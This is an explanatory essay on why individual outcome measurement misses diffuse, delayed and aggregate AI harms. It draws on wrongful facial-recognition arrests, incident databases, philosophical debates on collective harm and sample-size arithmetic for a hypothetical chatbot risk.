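# Diffuse, delayed and aggregate AI harms that individual outcome measurement misses

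## How AI harm is measured by its effects on people

Outcome measurement means judging an AI system by its recorded effects on people, such as arrests, lost income, injuries and deaths, and trying to work out which of them would have happened anyway. Other methods examine the model, the trained program that produces the system's outputs. Engineers run it on test questions, or researchers try to work out what its internal calculations are doing. Outcome measurement is appealing because outcomes are what most people care about in the end, and a court or a journalist can often establish them without technical knowledge.

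The most familiar way to measure AI harm is individual outcome measurement, which requires a particular person, a recorded injury and a link from the system to that injury. It works well for cases like a man going to jail because facial recognition software misidentified him, but much less well for harms that are spread thinly over very many people, appear years later or exist only at the level of a group.

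### A false match in Detroit

In October 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The surveillance footage was dim, and the thief wore a hat and never looked straight at the camera. Police ran a still through facial recognition software, which turns a face into a digital code and lists the database photos with the closest codes. The search returned an expired driver's licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. A detective then put Williams's current licence photo among five others and showed them to a security consultant, who had seen the theft only on the same footage. She picked Williams. A magistrate issued a warrant, and on 9 January 2020 two officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters. He spent about 30 hours in jail.

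That account comes from his lawyers in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), so it is one side's version. But White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit settled, agreeing to pay Williams $300,000 and to change how its police use facial recognition. According to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*, his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match.

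The case is easy to count as a harm because it includes a person, a recorded injury, a time, a comparison and a link to the system.

The person harmed is Williams, who can be identified, knows what happened to him and could sue. His injury is also on record as an arrest, a night in a cell and a criminal charge that was still pending when he went home. His humiliation in front of his daughters is an intangible harm, which is harder to document. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, distinguish intangible harm, such as psychological suffering, from tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify. They found that people who classify incidents disagree more often about intangible harm.

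The time is a single date, which an investigator can use to identify which records to pull and which version of the software was running.

Measuring harm also involves comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit when the thief was in the shop, and the software matched his expired licence photo rather than his current one. Without that match, nothing in his lawyers' account would have led the police to him.

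The link runs from the search result to the photo line-up, the warrant and the arrest. People made mistakes at several of these steps, and the police chief at the time called the detective's work sloppy. The link still holds, because under Hoffmann and Frase's definition the AI need not be the only cause of the harm, as long as the harm would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. In 2017, a driverless metro train run by AI hit a wall in Delhi because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm. They do count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the self-driving Uber that hit her had difficulty classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians.

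Their checklist has four items: an entity that experiences a harm or near miss, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system. The comparison is not a separate item because their definition of the link already includes it.

### Databases, audits and assessments

Lawsuits deal with harms one at a time, while incident databases try to collect them. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors review it and group all reports of the same event under one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) counts 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database on 10 March 2025, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that uses language models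 to sort the news. It has a separate category for hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. According to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, the purpose of collecting incidents is to learn how AI use leads to harm in practice rather than in theory.

Databases of this kind depend on press coverage. When Hoffmann and Frase looked at the AI Incident Database in 2023, more than 99 percent of its reports were in English, and they thought it probably leaned towards newsworthy harms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many cases go unreported. For example, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the number of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition at over a dozen in recent years,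 but that includes only the cases that became public. Nobody knew the total even for Detroit at the time of the settlement. That is presumably why the settlement requires the police to review their facial recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and tell a prosecutor about any arrest that lacked independent evidence (Fortune, 2024).

An audit approaches the same software from the other end. The auditor takes a large set of photos in which the identities are known, has the software compare photos of different people, and counts how often it wrongly declares a match. Doing this separately for each group gives a false positive rate per group:

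false positive rate = wrong matches ÷ comparisons between different people

A 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Williams's lawyers cite, found the highest false match rates for West African, East African and East Asian faces and the lowest for Eastern European ones. Rates differed between countries by up to a factor of 100, the difference between one false match in 100,000 comparisons and one in 1,000. NIST used good photographs, so its figures may understate the errors software makes on the grainy stills police give it. Williams is Black, and the lawyers say that NIST found far higher error rates for Black faces in two algorithms from one of the vendors whose products Detroit's system could run. That implies that men like him run a higher risk of a false match, but it doesn't show that a white man with a similar face would have escaped one.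 The audit also measures only errors, so linking them to injuries such as time in jail requires further evidence.

Impact assessments are meant to identify harms before they happen. An organisation that plans to use a system asks who will come into contact with it, what could go wrong for them, and what would limit the damage. The work is mostly qualitative. CASMI's *AI Safety*, a workshop report from a research centre at Northwestern University, describes a similar exercise in which practitioners from medicine, law and journalism listed as many harms and benefits as they could, grouped them, mapped them by likely impact, and then wrote scenarios of how a system might go wrong in their field. One speaker presented a "Human Impacts Scorecard", an attempt to quantify effects on wellbeing. Assessments can cover harms that no database has logged, which is an advantage over waiting for news reports.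 But they are forecasts, and they involve no measured outcomes until someone checks them against what happened to people.

### The comparison nobody observes

The comparison in the Williams case rests on something that never took place, namely 9 January 2020 without an arrest. The name for this is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person or group without the AI system. Statisticians have a notation for it. Let Y be some outcome, say hours in jail. Y(1) is the value of Y for a person if the police use the system, and Y(0) is its value for the same person, over the same period, if they don't. The effect of the system on that person is

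Y(1) − Y(0)

For Williams, Y(1) is about 30 and Y(0) is presumably 0, so the system cost him about 30 hours.

Williams lived through only one version of that January, so the value for the other can only be presumed. The same is true of every person and every system, because at most one of the two values can ever be observed. The zero is convincing because we already know that police do not normally arrest people whom nothing connects to a crime.

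Background knowledge is not always this helpful. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent 163 days in custody in 2025, from 14 July to 24 December, over bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026) reported that a neighbouring police force had used Clearview AI, a search tool built on billions of photos from the internet, and had sent Fargo police a report naming her as a potential suspect. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota, and bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The case has an identifiable person, known dates and injuries that go well beyond the jail time. Her complaint alleges that she lost her home, her car and her belongings, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over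 AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) lists continuing trauma and panic attacks among her claims.

Y(0), the outcome without the system, is hard to know in this case. Fargo's police chief said that his investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI", but Sottile could not establish what other evidence they had. The police also said they could not determine whether the months in a Tennessee jail came from a probation violation or from a fight over extradition. If some of those days had another cause, Lipps might have spent them in jail without any face match, and the effect of the system would be smaller than 163 days. Her lawyers dispute the police account and say an officer used the software as a shortcut around basic investigation. They may well be right, but the dispute is about an outcome nobody observed, in a case that at first looked as plain as the one in Detroit. Editors of the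 AI Incident Database constantly face this problem. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write that the causal claim behind an incident is counterfactual by nature and can be impossible to settle.

Averages are another matter, and the reason is a small piece of algebra. Write E for the average over a group. Then

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

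The left side is the average of differences that nobody can see. The right side is the difference between two averages, which can come from different people.

Suppose a welfare office randomly assigns 1,000 claimants to be checked by an algorithm and another 1,000 to be checked by caseworkers. A later review finds that the office wrongly stopped payments to 50 people in the algorithm group and 30 in the caseworker group. Because the assignment was random, the caseworker group gives a fair estimate of what would have happened to the algorithm group without the algorithm, subject to random variation. The estimated average effect is 50/1,000 − 30/1,000 = 0.02, or 20 extra wrongful stops per thousand claimants.

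We can't tell from the data which of the 50 people the algorithm harmed, or even how many. All of them received a letter stopping their money, but some would have received the same letter from a caseworker. Two different cases would both give 0.02. Caseworkers might have failed 30 of the same people, in which case the algorithm added 20 victims. Or they might have treated all 50 correctly but wronged 30 others, in which case the algorithm harmed 50 people and spared 30.

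The estimate also assumes that the treatment of one claimant does not affect other claimants' outcomes. Statisticians call it interference when one person's use of a system changes other people's outcomes. The comparison group then no longer shows what would have happened without the system.

### Why two research fields disagree about this

AI ethics and AI safety overlap, but they developed from different concerns. People in AI ethics tend to judge systems by their current effects on people, such as who loses a benefit, who is refused a loan, and whose face the software misidentifies. CASMI, for example, criticizes testing that is "abstracted away from human impact". People in AI safety worry more about systems that are just emerging or don't exist yet, especially those whose reasoning goes beyond what a human can follow. Some of them doubt that the tools of AI ethics will work on such systems.

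NIST can score a face-matching algorithm because it knows which photos show the same person. If a system proposes an economic policy or an engineering design that no reviewer can check, there is no error rate to compare between groups. Impact assessments have a similar weakness, since people who cannot follow a system's reasoning will struggle to imagine what it might do.

One reply to this, which is a reconstruction and not any particular author's position, is that counting injured people requires no understanding of the model. The outcome Y is a fact about a person, such as hours in a cell or money missing from an account, and it is just as easy to measure however strange the system becomes. On this view, a superhuman AI and a crude spreadsheet are judged by the same test, which is how people fare under each.

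Actual cases support the reply to a fair extent. Williams could point to his drive home from work. Bank records got Lipps released. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the suspect cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge has since let his suit against the detective go ahead. None of the three had to inspect the algorithm to show that it had picked the wrong person. Entries in the AI Incident Database similarly rely on news reports that often lack technical detail about the system.

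The reply fits the field's published metrics less well. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) extracted 791 measures of whether AI systems live up to ethical principles from 257 computing papers. Of these, 57 percent assessed the model and 43 percent its output (a measure could count under both), while about 25 percent assessed the interaction between users and outputs. The paper found little documentation of how the measures relate to harms that users experience. Much of ethics measurement is therefore model testing, and the safety researchers' doubt applies fully to it. The reply defends only measurement that tracks effects on people, and such measurement can't detect harm until someone has been hurt, which is a serious problem if the first injury could be very large.

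Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) argue in *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* that the vocabulary of surveillance, bias and opacity covers a relatively small proportion of the ways algorithms do damage. The forms that researchers fill in are similarly narrow. Annotators using one taxonomy for the AI Incident Database must record whether a specific harmed entity is potentially identifiable, and are told to answer "No" if they can only describe a class or subgroup.

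Harms can also be hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not say when the faulty components entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many of the children had gone into foster care. Those families could at least be identified, but the same editors also ask what an incident database should do about a harm that emerges across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. They file such cases anyway, and concede that these are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Both problems weaken the reply to the safety researchers that anyone can count the injured, because it may be impossible to say who was injured or when.

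## Diffuse, delayed and aggregate harm defined

Harms that individual outcome measurement misses can be diffuse, delayed or aggregate. These properties are easy to confuse because a single harm often has more than one of them, but each can also occur alone.

A harm is *diffuse* if its effect on each person is too small or too uncertain for anyone to see in that person's case. Suppose a bank rounds every monthly interest payment down to the whole cent. The average customer loses half a cent a month, or six cents a year, and would have to recalculate the interest to notice. With ten million customers, the bank makes $600,000 a year. A serious injury can also be a diffuse harm if it could have had another cause. If a smoker who worked with asbestos gets lung cancer, a doctor can't tell from his case alone whether he would have had it without the asbestos.

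A harm is *delayed* if it appears after the period in which anyone is measuring or deciding. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that is rarely caused by anything but asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure. A doctor who examined asbestos workers a year after exposure would find nothing, though forty years later the cause might be in little doubt. Whether a harm counts as delayed therefore depends partly on who is looking and for how long. A harm that takes six months to appear is delayed for a four-week trial but not for a two-year one.

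A harm is *aggregate* if it arises from many people's use together and a comparison of users with non-users cannot reveal it. (Users here include anyone exposed, willingly or not.) A bank run is an example. Suppose 1,000 people each keep $1,000 in an uninsured bank, which holds $200,000 in cash and has lent out the other $800,000. If it has to sell the loans in a hurry, it gets half their value. A rumour spreads and 600 customers withdraw everything, which uses up the $600,000 the bank can raise. The other 400 get nothing. Comparing the two groups suggests that withdrawing saved people $1,000 each, which is true for any one customer. Yet the withdrawals together cost the customers $400,000. Comparing the bank with a similar one that had no run would reveal this loss, but comparing its customers with each other does not.

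A harm can be both aggregate and delayed. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a village that lives off a small lake. Taking one extra fish makes no apparent difference to the stock, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the remaining fish cannot reproduce fast enough, the stock crashes and the whole village suffers.

Three yes-or-no properties are independent if all eight combinations can occur. The table gives an example of each combination, assuming that measurement stops after a few months.

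| Case | Diffuse | Delayed | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrest after a face match | No | No | No |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos | No | Yes | No |
| A tiny fee taken from millions of accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Bank run | No | No | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overfished lake | No | Yes | Yes |
| A minute's delay on a crowded road | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slow loss of public trust in the courts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

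The harm from leaded petrol was diffuse because lead in exhaust fumes lowered the average child's IQ by a few points, much less than the ordinary differences between children. It was delayed because the loss showed up years later, at school. But it wasn't aggregate, since researchers could compare children who had more lead in their blood with children who had less. The harm from the crowded road is aggregate because bus passengers sit in the same traffic as the drivers who cause it, so comparing the two groups would not show that the traffic slows anyone down.

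### Rare, unreported and uncertain harms

A diffuse harm may have millions of victims, unlike a rare harm, which has few. Wrongful arrests after a false face match seem to be rare, but Robert Williams, who was arrested this way, could name the day and hour it happened.

Unreported harms leave evidence that nobody has collected. When the US government began using the identification service ID.me for unemployment benefits, the software failed to recognise the face of one claimant, Bill Baine, who then went months without payments. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) reports that the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40 percent in the three weeks after the switch. Some of those who dropped out were presumably fraudsters, and it is unclear how many were like Baine. But people in his position know that their payments stopped, so a decent survey could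 count them. The same system probably also did diffuse harm. Thomas and Bartolo mention the time the public spends on hold and the damage to trust in public services, neither of which would leave many people with an individual loss as clear as Baine's.

Uncertainty describes the state of the evidence about a harm. Thomas and Bartolo believe that platforms such as Facebook have played a significant role in elections from the Philippines to Brazil, but say it can be difficult to quantify how much, so the size of the harm is uncertain. A diffuse harm can be quite certain for a population even if nobody can tell how much it affected any particular adult, as is now the case with leaded petrol. A predicted harm is not necessarily a delayed one, because the prediction may be wrong.

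### Individual, collective and societal harm

Diffuse, delayed and aggregate describe how a harm spreads, when it appears and how it arises. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha instead sorts harms into three types by whose interests they damage. Individual harm damages the interests of an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to each other. Societal harm damages an interest of society at large, which in her view goes "over and above the sum of individual interests".

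Smuha's main example is a biased facial recognition system, which can cause individual, collective and societal harm. It harms a Black man if it leads the police to discriminate against him, and Black people collectively if this happens to many of them. Smuha argues that it also harms society, because people of any skin colour have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, even if the system never scans their faces. She makes the same argument about courts and public offices that rely on software their staff can't assess, since even people who never go to court have an interest in the integrity of the justice system.

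She argues that societal harm doesn't reduce to the other two because it involves everybody's interest in an equal society, which is different from the interest in not suffering discrimination held by those whom the system might misjudge. Adding up the losses of the people the system scanned would therefore leave something out. It doesn't quite follow that the harm exceeds the sum of *everyone's* losses. If each of ten million residents is slightly worse off for living in a less equal country, one could describe the harm as ten million small individual losses, which would make it diffuse.

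Smuha also lists features that make societal harm hard to challenge, and several resemble the three properties. Her "threshold problem" arises when a person's loss seems too small to justify a complaint. This is close to diffuseness, but a $5 overcharge on a phone bill raises the same problem and isn't diffuse, because the customer can see it. She says societal harm often appears only in the longer term, which makes it delayed. She also says it typically comes from widespread or repeated use rather than a single occurrence, which is part of what makes a harm aggregate.

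The mapping is loose, however. Collective harm can be diffuse, like the rounding fee, or severe for each victim, like mesothelioma. Any of her three types can be delayed. Aggregate harm also need not be societal, because "societal" describes who has lost something and "aggregate" means that comparing individuals won't reveal the loss. The bank run, for example, was an aggregate harm that took money from 400 particular people.

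Two more of the problems she describes affect what gets recorded. The knowledge gap problem is that people don't know an opaque system has harmed them, or can't prove it. The egocentrism problem is that people consent to a practice because they gain from it, even though it harms others, so they have nothing to report.

Smuha adds the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody can say who caused it. With AI, she finds this problem among the components of a system, among the staff of the organisation that uses the system, and across the network of organisations that use similar systems. Moral philosophers have debated a simpler version of the problem since the 1980s.

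### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) asks the reader to imagine a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the bad old days each torturer had one victim, whose electric shock machine he turned up a thousand notches, to severe pain. Then the torturers change their method. In the new version, as the writer Julian Sanchez retells it, each torturer's dial slightly increases the current in all thousand machines. The puzzle goes as follows:

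1. Each victim still receives a thousand notches of current, one from each torturer, and is in as much pain as before.
2. Each torturer still adds a thousand notches in total, one for each victim.
3. No victim can feel the difference that one notch makes.
4. So each torturer can say that if he had stayed at home, nobody would have felt any better.

Parfit thought the torturers acted just as wrongly as before. But if an act can be wrong only because of the harm it does, none of them seems to have done anything wrong, which is hard to believe.

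Parfit offered two explanations. One is that a person's pain can get worse without their noticing, so each torturer does inflict a thousand tiny harms. The other is that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The philosopher Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that this second explanation doesn't say who belongs to the set. A torturer whose notch made no difference can reply that the other 999 did the harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) also criticised Parfit, arguing that probabilistic risk assessment deals better with imperceptible effects on large numbers of people.

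Kagan argues that the case is impossible as described. He uses a version with one victim and a thousand switches. When no switches are on, the victim says he is not in pain. If one more switch never makes a perceptible difference, he must give the same answer with one switch on, then two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand switches on, he is in agony and says so. His answer must therefore change at some point, so at least one switch makes a difference to how he feels.

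Kagan suggests that the change could be so subtle that the victim reports mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten. The victim might also feel no difference when he directly compares neighbouring settings, such as 66 and 67, even though 67 feels different from no current and 66 doesn't.

Once some act must cross a threshold, Kagan can use ordinary expected value. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers it. A customer who doesn't know where in the cycle she is has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, so her expected effect is

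1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

More generally, if n acts together cause harm B and one of them triggers all of it, each act has an expected harm of B/n. If B is greater than the acts' total benefit, each act does more harm than good in expectation.

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky objects that there may be no precise trigger. Her argument is related to the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains with a heap of wheat. No single grain seems to turn something too small to be a heap into one, although enough grains clearly do. Nefsky thinks there may likewise be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't.

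She also questions whether a change in the victim's answer would prove that the latest switch caused it. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending Kagan's side, quotes her example of a machine that displays only whole kilovolts while someone raises the charge a nanovolt at a time. Near one kilovolt, some fluctuation in the machine or the room could change the display at any moment, so when it does change, the last nanovolt probably wasn't responsible. Similarly, the victim's answer might change at setting 67 for reasons unrelated to the 67th switch.

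The post replies that Nefsky confuses the latest increase with the decisive one. If the fluctuations are held fixed, there must be some lowest charge at which the display would have switched. Whichever nanovolt brought the charge up to that level made the difference, even if someone added it before the latest increase. The post also argues that only our label "healthy" is vague in the lake example. The population gradually gets worse at replenishing itself.

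This seems right about machines and fish, but pain is a harder case. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, concludes that on our best theories of vagueness there is a threshold in every case of this kind, so Nefsky has found serious flaws in Kagan's argument without refuting its conclusion. But the threshold may be imperceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may do no harm that counts. Other philosophers side more firmly with Nefsky; *What Is the Point of Helping?*, for example, calls Kagan's approach untenable for the reasons she gave.

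B/n also has a more practical problem. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Nefsky's later survey of the debate draws on the argument that supply chains contain buffers. Someone who knows enough about these buffers may be confident that a purchase is far from a trigger, in which case its expected effect is smaller than the average.

The torturers' victims are in agony, and any record of their condition would show it, but nobody can see what each torturer contributes. An investigator who compares a thousand switches with none will find all of the harm, but one who compares 778 with 777 will probably find nothing. Hoffmann and Frase's definition of AI harm has the same difficulty if a thousand systems each contribute one notch, because it requires that the harm would not have occurred without the system. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*,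 proposes a looser link, on which an act can be one of many causes because it brings the outcome closer to happening, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. That would let an investigator count each system as a cause, but it wouldn't make any one system's contribution easier to detect.

The rounding fee reverses the torturers' case because it has one cause and millions of tiny losses. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) sets out Parfit's argument against a "triviality threshold", a size below which losses don't count. Suppose a community of just over a million people always chooses to give one person an extra year of life over giving everyone else an extra minute. If it makes that choice once for each member, everyone gains a year but gives up about a million minutes, which is nearly two years. Everyone ends up worse off, even though each minute was trivial.

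### Worse off than otherwise

Whether someone can suffer a harm without knowing it depends on what harm is. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, found that the overwhelming majority of articles on AI harm don't define it. Those that do usually follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to an interest, meaning something in which a person has a stake.

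Feinberg's view is a version of the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the notation used for the Williams case, with well-being W in place of hours in jail, an AI system harms a person if

W(1) < W(0)

and the size of the harm is W(0) − W(1).

The formula does not require that anyone behaved badly. Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and Diberardino and colleagues criticise her for merging harm with wrong. An algorithm that sets the best radiation dose for a cancer patient leads to physical damage without wronging the patient. Their broader sense of harm is more useful for measurement because investigators can ask whether people are worse off before they decide who is to blame.

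Self-ratings can miss a harm when a person's own standard has shifted. Suppose a woman used to want two independent sources before she believed a surprising claim, but after five years of confident answers from a chatbot, she is content with one. Researchers show her 20 false claims and she accepts nine. Without the chatbot, she would have accepted four. She rates her ability to judge claims at eight out of ten, and she would have given the same rating without the chatbot. Her rating therefore shows no loss, even though she accepts five more false claims.

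The account doesn't require her to notice the loss, so it allows that the chatbot may have harmed her. Whether it did depends on what well-being consists of, which the account leaves open. If only feelings matter, as hedonists believe, she has lost nothing unless one of her false beliefs later makes her unhappy. Feinberg counted "intellectual acuity" among people's interests, so on his view she is probably worse off. Diberardino and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which someone has adapted to their situation and doesn't feel a setback that would be obvious to reasonable people.

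But people also change their standards for good reasons. If the chatbot is more reliable than the sources she used to check, relying on it alone might be sensible, and researchers need a reason to overrule her judgment. The number of false claims she accepts is a fairly good one, because it doesn't depend on what she now thinks is good enough. Also testing how many true claims she accepts would be better, since she may have just become more trusting of all claims. A survey that asked only whether she was satisfied would miss the change.

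In the welfare office example, the algorithm wrongly stopped payments to 50 people. If caseworkers would have done the same to 30 of them, then by the formula the algorithm did not harm those 30, although it left them without money. Diberardino and colleagues call the general difficulty the pre-emption problem. If one harm prevents a greater one, a counterfactual account doesn't count the lesser one as a harm. Some philosophers therefore define harming a person as putting them in a bad state, and others as depriving them of certain basic goods. Neither definition requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. These definitions may well describe the experience of the 30 better, but they are less useful for deciding whether to replace the caseworkers.

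Very long delays create another problem, because a large change in how people live affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so, after a few generations, who exists. The *Transcript of a talk on the non-identity problem by Derek Parfit* describes a cheap policy that will kill many people in the future. Under the more expensive alternative those people would never have been born, so the cheap policy isn't worse for any of them. Each of them has a W(1) but no W(0) to subtract it from. Parfit thought the deaths would be just as bad anyway, which he called the No-Difference View. If he was right, an effect can be bad without making any particular person worse off. Researchers could still compare how well people live under each policy, though the people would be different.

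### Goods that belong to a community

The No-Difference View still concerns how people's lives go. A more radical possibility is that some losses fall on a community and not just on its members. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gave the example of living in a tolerant society. Jeremy Waldron used the term "communal goods" for things like fraternity or the conviviality of a good party, whose value we can't understand by adding up what each person separately gets from them.

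Privacy may be partly like this. Thomas and Bartolo quote the writer Maciej Ceglowski, who describes "ambient privacy" as a property of the world around us, not of people or their data. Someone who has never shared any data still lives in a society where people watch what they say. Groups can also lose secrets that no member gave away. For example, an exercise app's map of anonymous running routes can reveal where soldiers train.

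Someone who believes that every group harm is a sum of individual losses can reasonably reply that the map matters because an enemy might attack particular soldiers, and that surveillance matters because particular people become afraid to speak. If no one's life went any worse, now or later, it is hard to see what anyone has lost. A good that takes a group to produce may still be worth only what it does for people. A party needs several guests, for example, but its value could lie entirely in their enjoyment of it. Even Raz held that anything good is good because of what it contributes to human lives.

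The strongest cases for communal goods are those in which the individual records look identical. Two towns might have residents who are equally healthy, rich and content, but people in the first would defend a minority if someone threatened it, and people in the second would not. Even if nobody has made any threats so far, the first town seems to have something valuable that the second lacks. One could reply that the minority in the second town is at greater risk, and that this risk is already a fact about individuals. This is plausible, but one could learn about the risk only by studying how the neighbours would behave, which the minority's individual records don't show.

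If group harms are sums of individual losses, perfect individual records would in principle capture every harm. They would have to include losses as small as half a cent, follow people for life and use tests that don't depend on shifting standards. They would also have to give each person's outcome in a world where *nobody* used the system. If we compare the outcome of a customer who withdrew her money in the bank run with what would have happened had she alone left it there, the run looks like a benefit to her. If we compare everyone's outcomes with a world without the run, the records show that 400 people lost $1,000 each. Nobody has records like these, but on this view the obstacle is missing information.

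If some goods belong to a community, even perfect individual records would leave out part of the harm, so researchers would also have to measure the community itself. Smuha argues that this is possible to some extent, because even an interest as abstract as the rule of law can be broken down into more concrete elements. She points to the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, which scores whole countries. A falling score could reveal a loss that no citizen had reported, but researchers would need to know what the score would have been without AI before they could blame AI for the fall.

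## Small effects spread over very many people

If a bank rounds down its customers' interest, an auditor could add up the missing half-cents from its payment records. Most diffuse harms leave no such record. If a chatbot slightly raises its users' risk of a problem that non-users also have, the extra cases look like all the others. Researchers can find the harm only by comparing rates, and for a small effect on a rare outcome, that requires data on a very large number of people.

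### A trial with 33 million people

Suppose a severe psychiatric emergency happens to 10 in every 100,000 people a year, and using a certain chatbot raises that rate by 10 percent, to 11 in 100,000. For any one user, the added risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, too small to notice. But if 1.2 billion people use the chatbot, it adds 12,000 emergencies a year.

The cleanest way to detect this would be a trial that randomly assigns some people to use the chatbot and others to go without it, then counts the emergencies in each group after a year. A trial can find an effect that isn't there, or miss one that is. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of the first mistake (the significance level) and a 20 percent chance of the second, which gives the trial 80 percent power. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual approximate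 formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of each mistake the researchers accept. For 5 percent significance and 80 percent power they are 1.960 and 0.842, according to *Statistical primer*. For the chatbot, then,

n = 2.802² × (0.00009999 + 0.00010999) ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 16.5 million.

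The two groups together would need about 33 million people.

The number is so large because of random variation. With 16.5 million people in each group, the expected number of emergencies is about 1,650 without the chatbot and 1,815 with it. Chance typically moves that difference of 165 up or down by about 59, so the expected difference is 2.8 times the random variation, as the formula requires. With 100,000 people in each group, which is still a very big trial, the expected numbers are 10 without the chatbot and 11 with it. In more than a third of such trials, the chatbot group would have fewer emergencies than the other group.

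The formula divides by the square of the difference in rates, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the required trial size. The rarity of the outcome affects the required size just as much. The rates in this table are hypothetical, and the last column assumes 1.2 billion users.

| Cases per 100,000 a year without the chatbot | With the chatbot | People needed in each group | Extra cases a year |
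|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 64 million | 6,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 16.5 million | 12,000 |
| 10 | 12 | 4.3 million | 24,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 163,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 14,800 | 12 million |

An ordinary large trial can detect a 10 percent rise in something that happens to one person in ten, but not the same relative rise in something that happens to one in 10,000. It could therefore miss 12,000 psychiatric emergencies a year, which would be a scandal if people knew about them.

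A real trial would be even harder, because people don't always follow their assignments. If 30 percent of the group without the chatbot used it anyway, that group's rate would rise to 10.3 and the gap would shrink to 0.7. The trial would then need about 34 million people in each group.

### Which cases were extra

Suppose researchers somehow knew the two rates exactly. They would know that 132,000 users had an emergency in a year, and that 120,000 would have been expected without the chatbot. The excess fraction is the share of cases above the expected number, in this case 12,000 ÷ 132,000. It depends only on the relative risk, RR, which is the rate with the exposure divided by the rate without it:

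excess fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR = (1.1 − 1) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 9 percent

A psychiatrist who would otherwise have seen ten of these patients now sees eleven. All eleven used the chatbot, and their symptoms don't show which of them would not have had an emergency without it. The 12,000 are statistical victims, meaning that their number can be estimated but nobody can identify them individually. It would be false to say that AI caused all 132,000 emergencies, and the rates alone can't establish that it caused any particular one.

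The 12,000 extra emergencies are a net figure, like the 20 extra wrongful stops at the welfare office. The chatbot may also have talked some people out of a crisis, so each patient's chance of being a victim could be higher than 9 percent. If the chatbot caused 42,000 emergencies and prevented 30,000, the total would still be 132,000, but it would have caused nearly a third of them.

The probability of causation is the chance that someone who was exposed and suffered the outcome would have escaped it without the exposure. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland showed in 1989 that population data generally confine this probability to a range. As *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) sets out their result, the lower end of the range is

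1 − 1/RR

or zero if that is negative. This is the excess fraction written another way. The upper end is

P(no outcome without exposure) ÷ P(outcome with exposure)

or 100 percent if that is smaller. For the chatbot the second expression is 0.9999 ÷ 0.00011, which is over 9,000, so the upper end is 100 percent. The probability that the chatbot caused a given patient's emergency is therefore somewhere between 9 and 100 percent.

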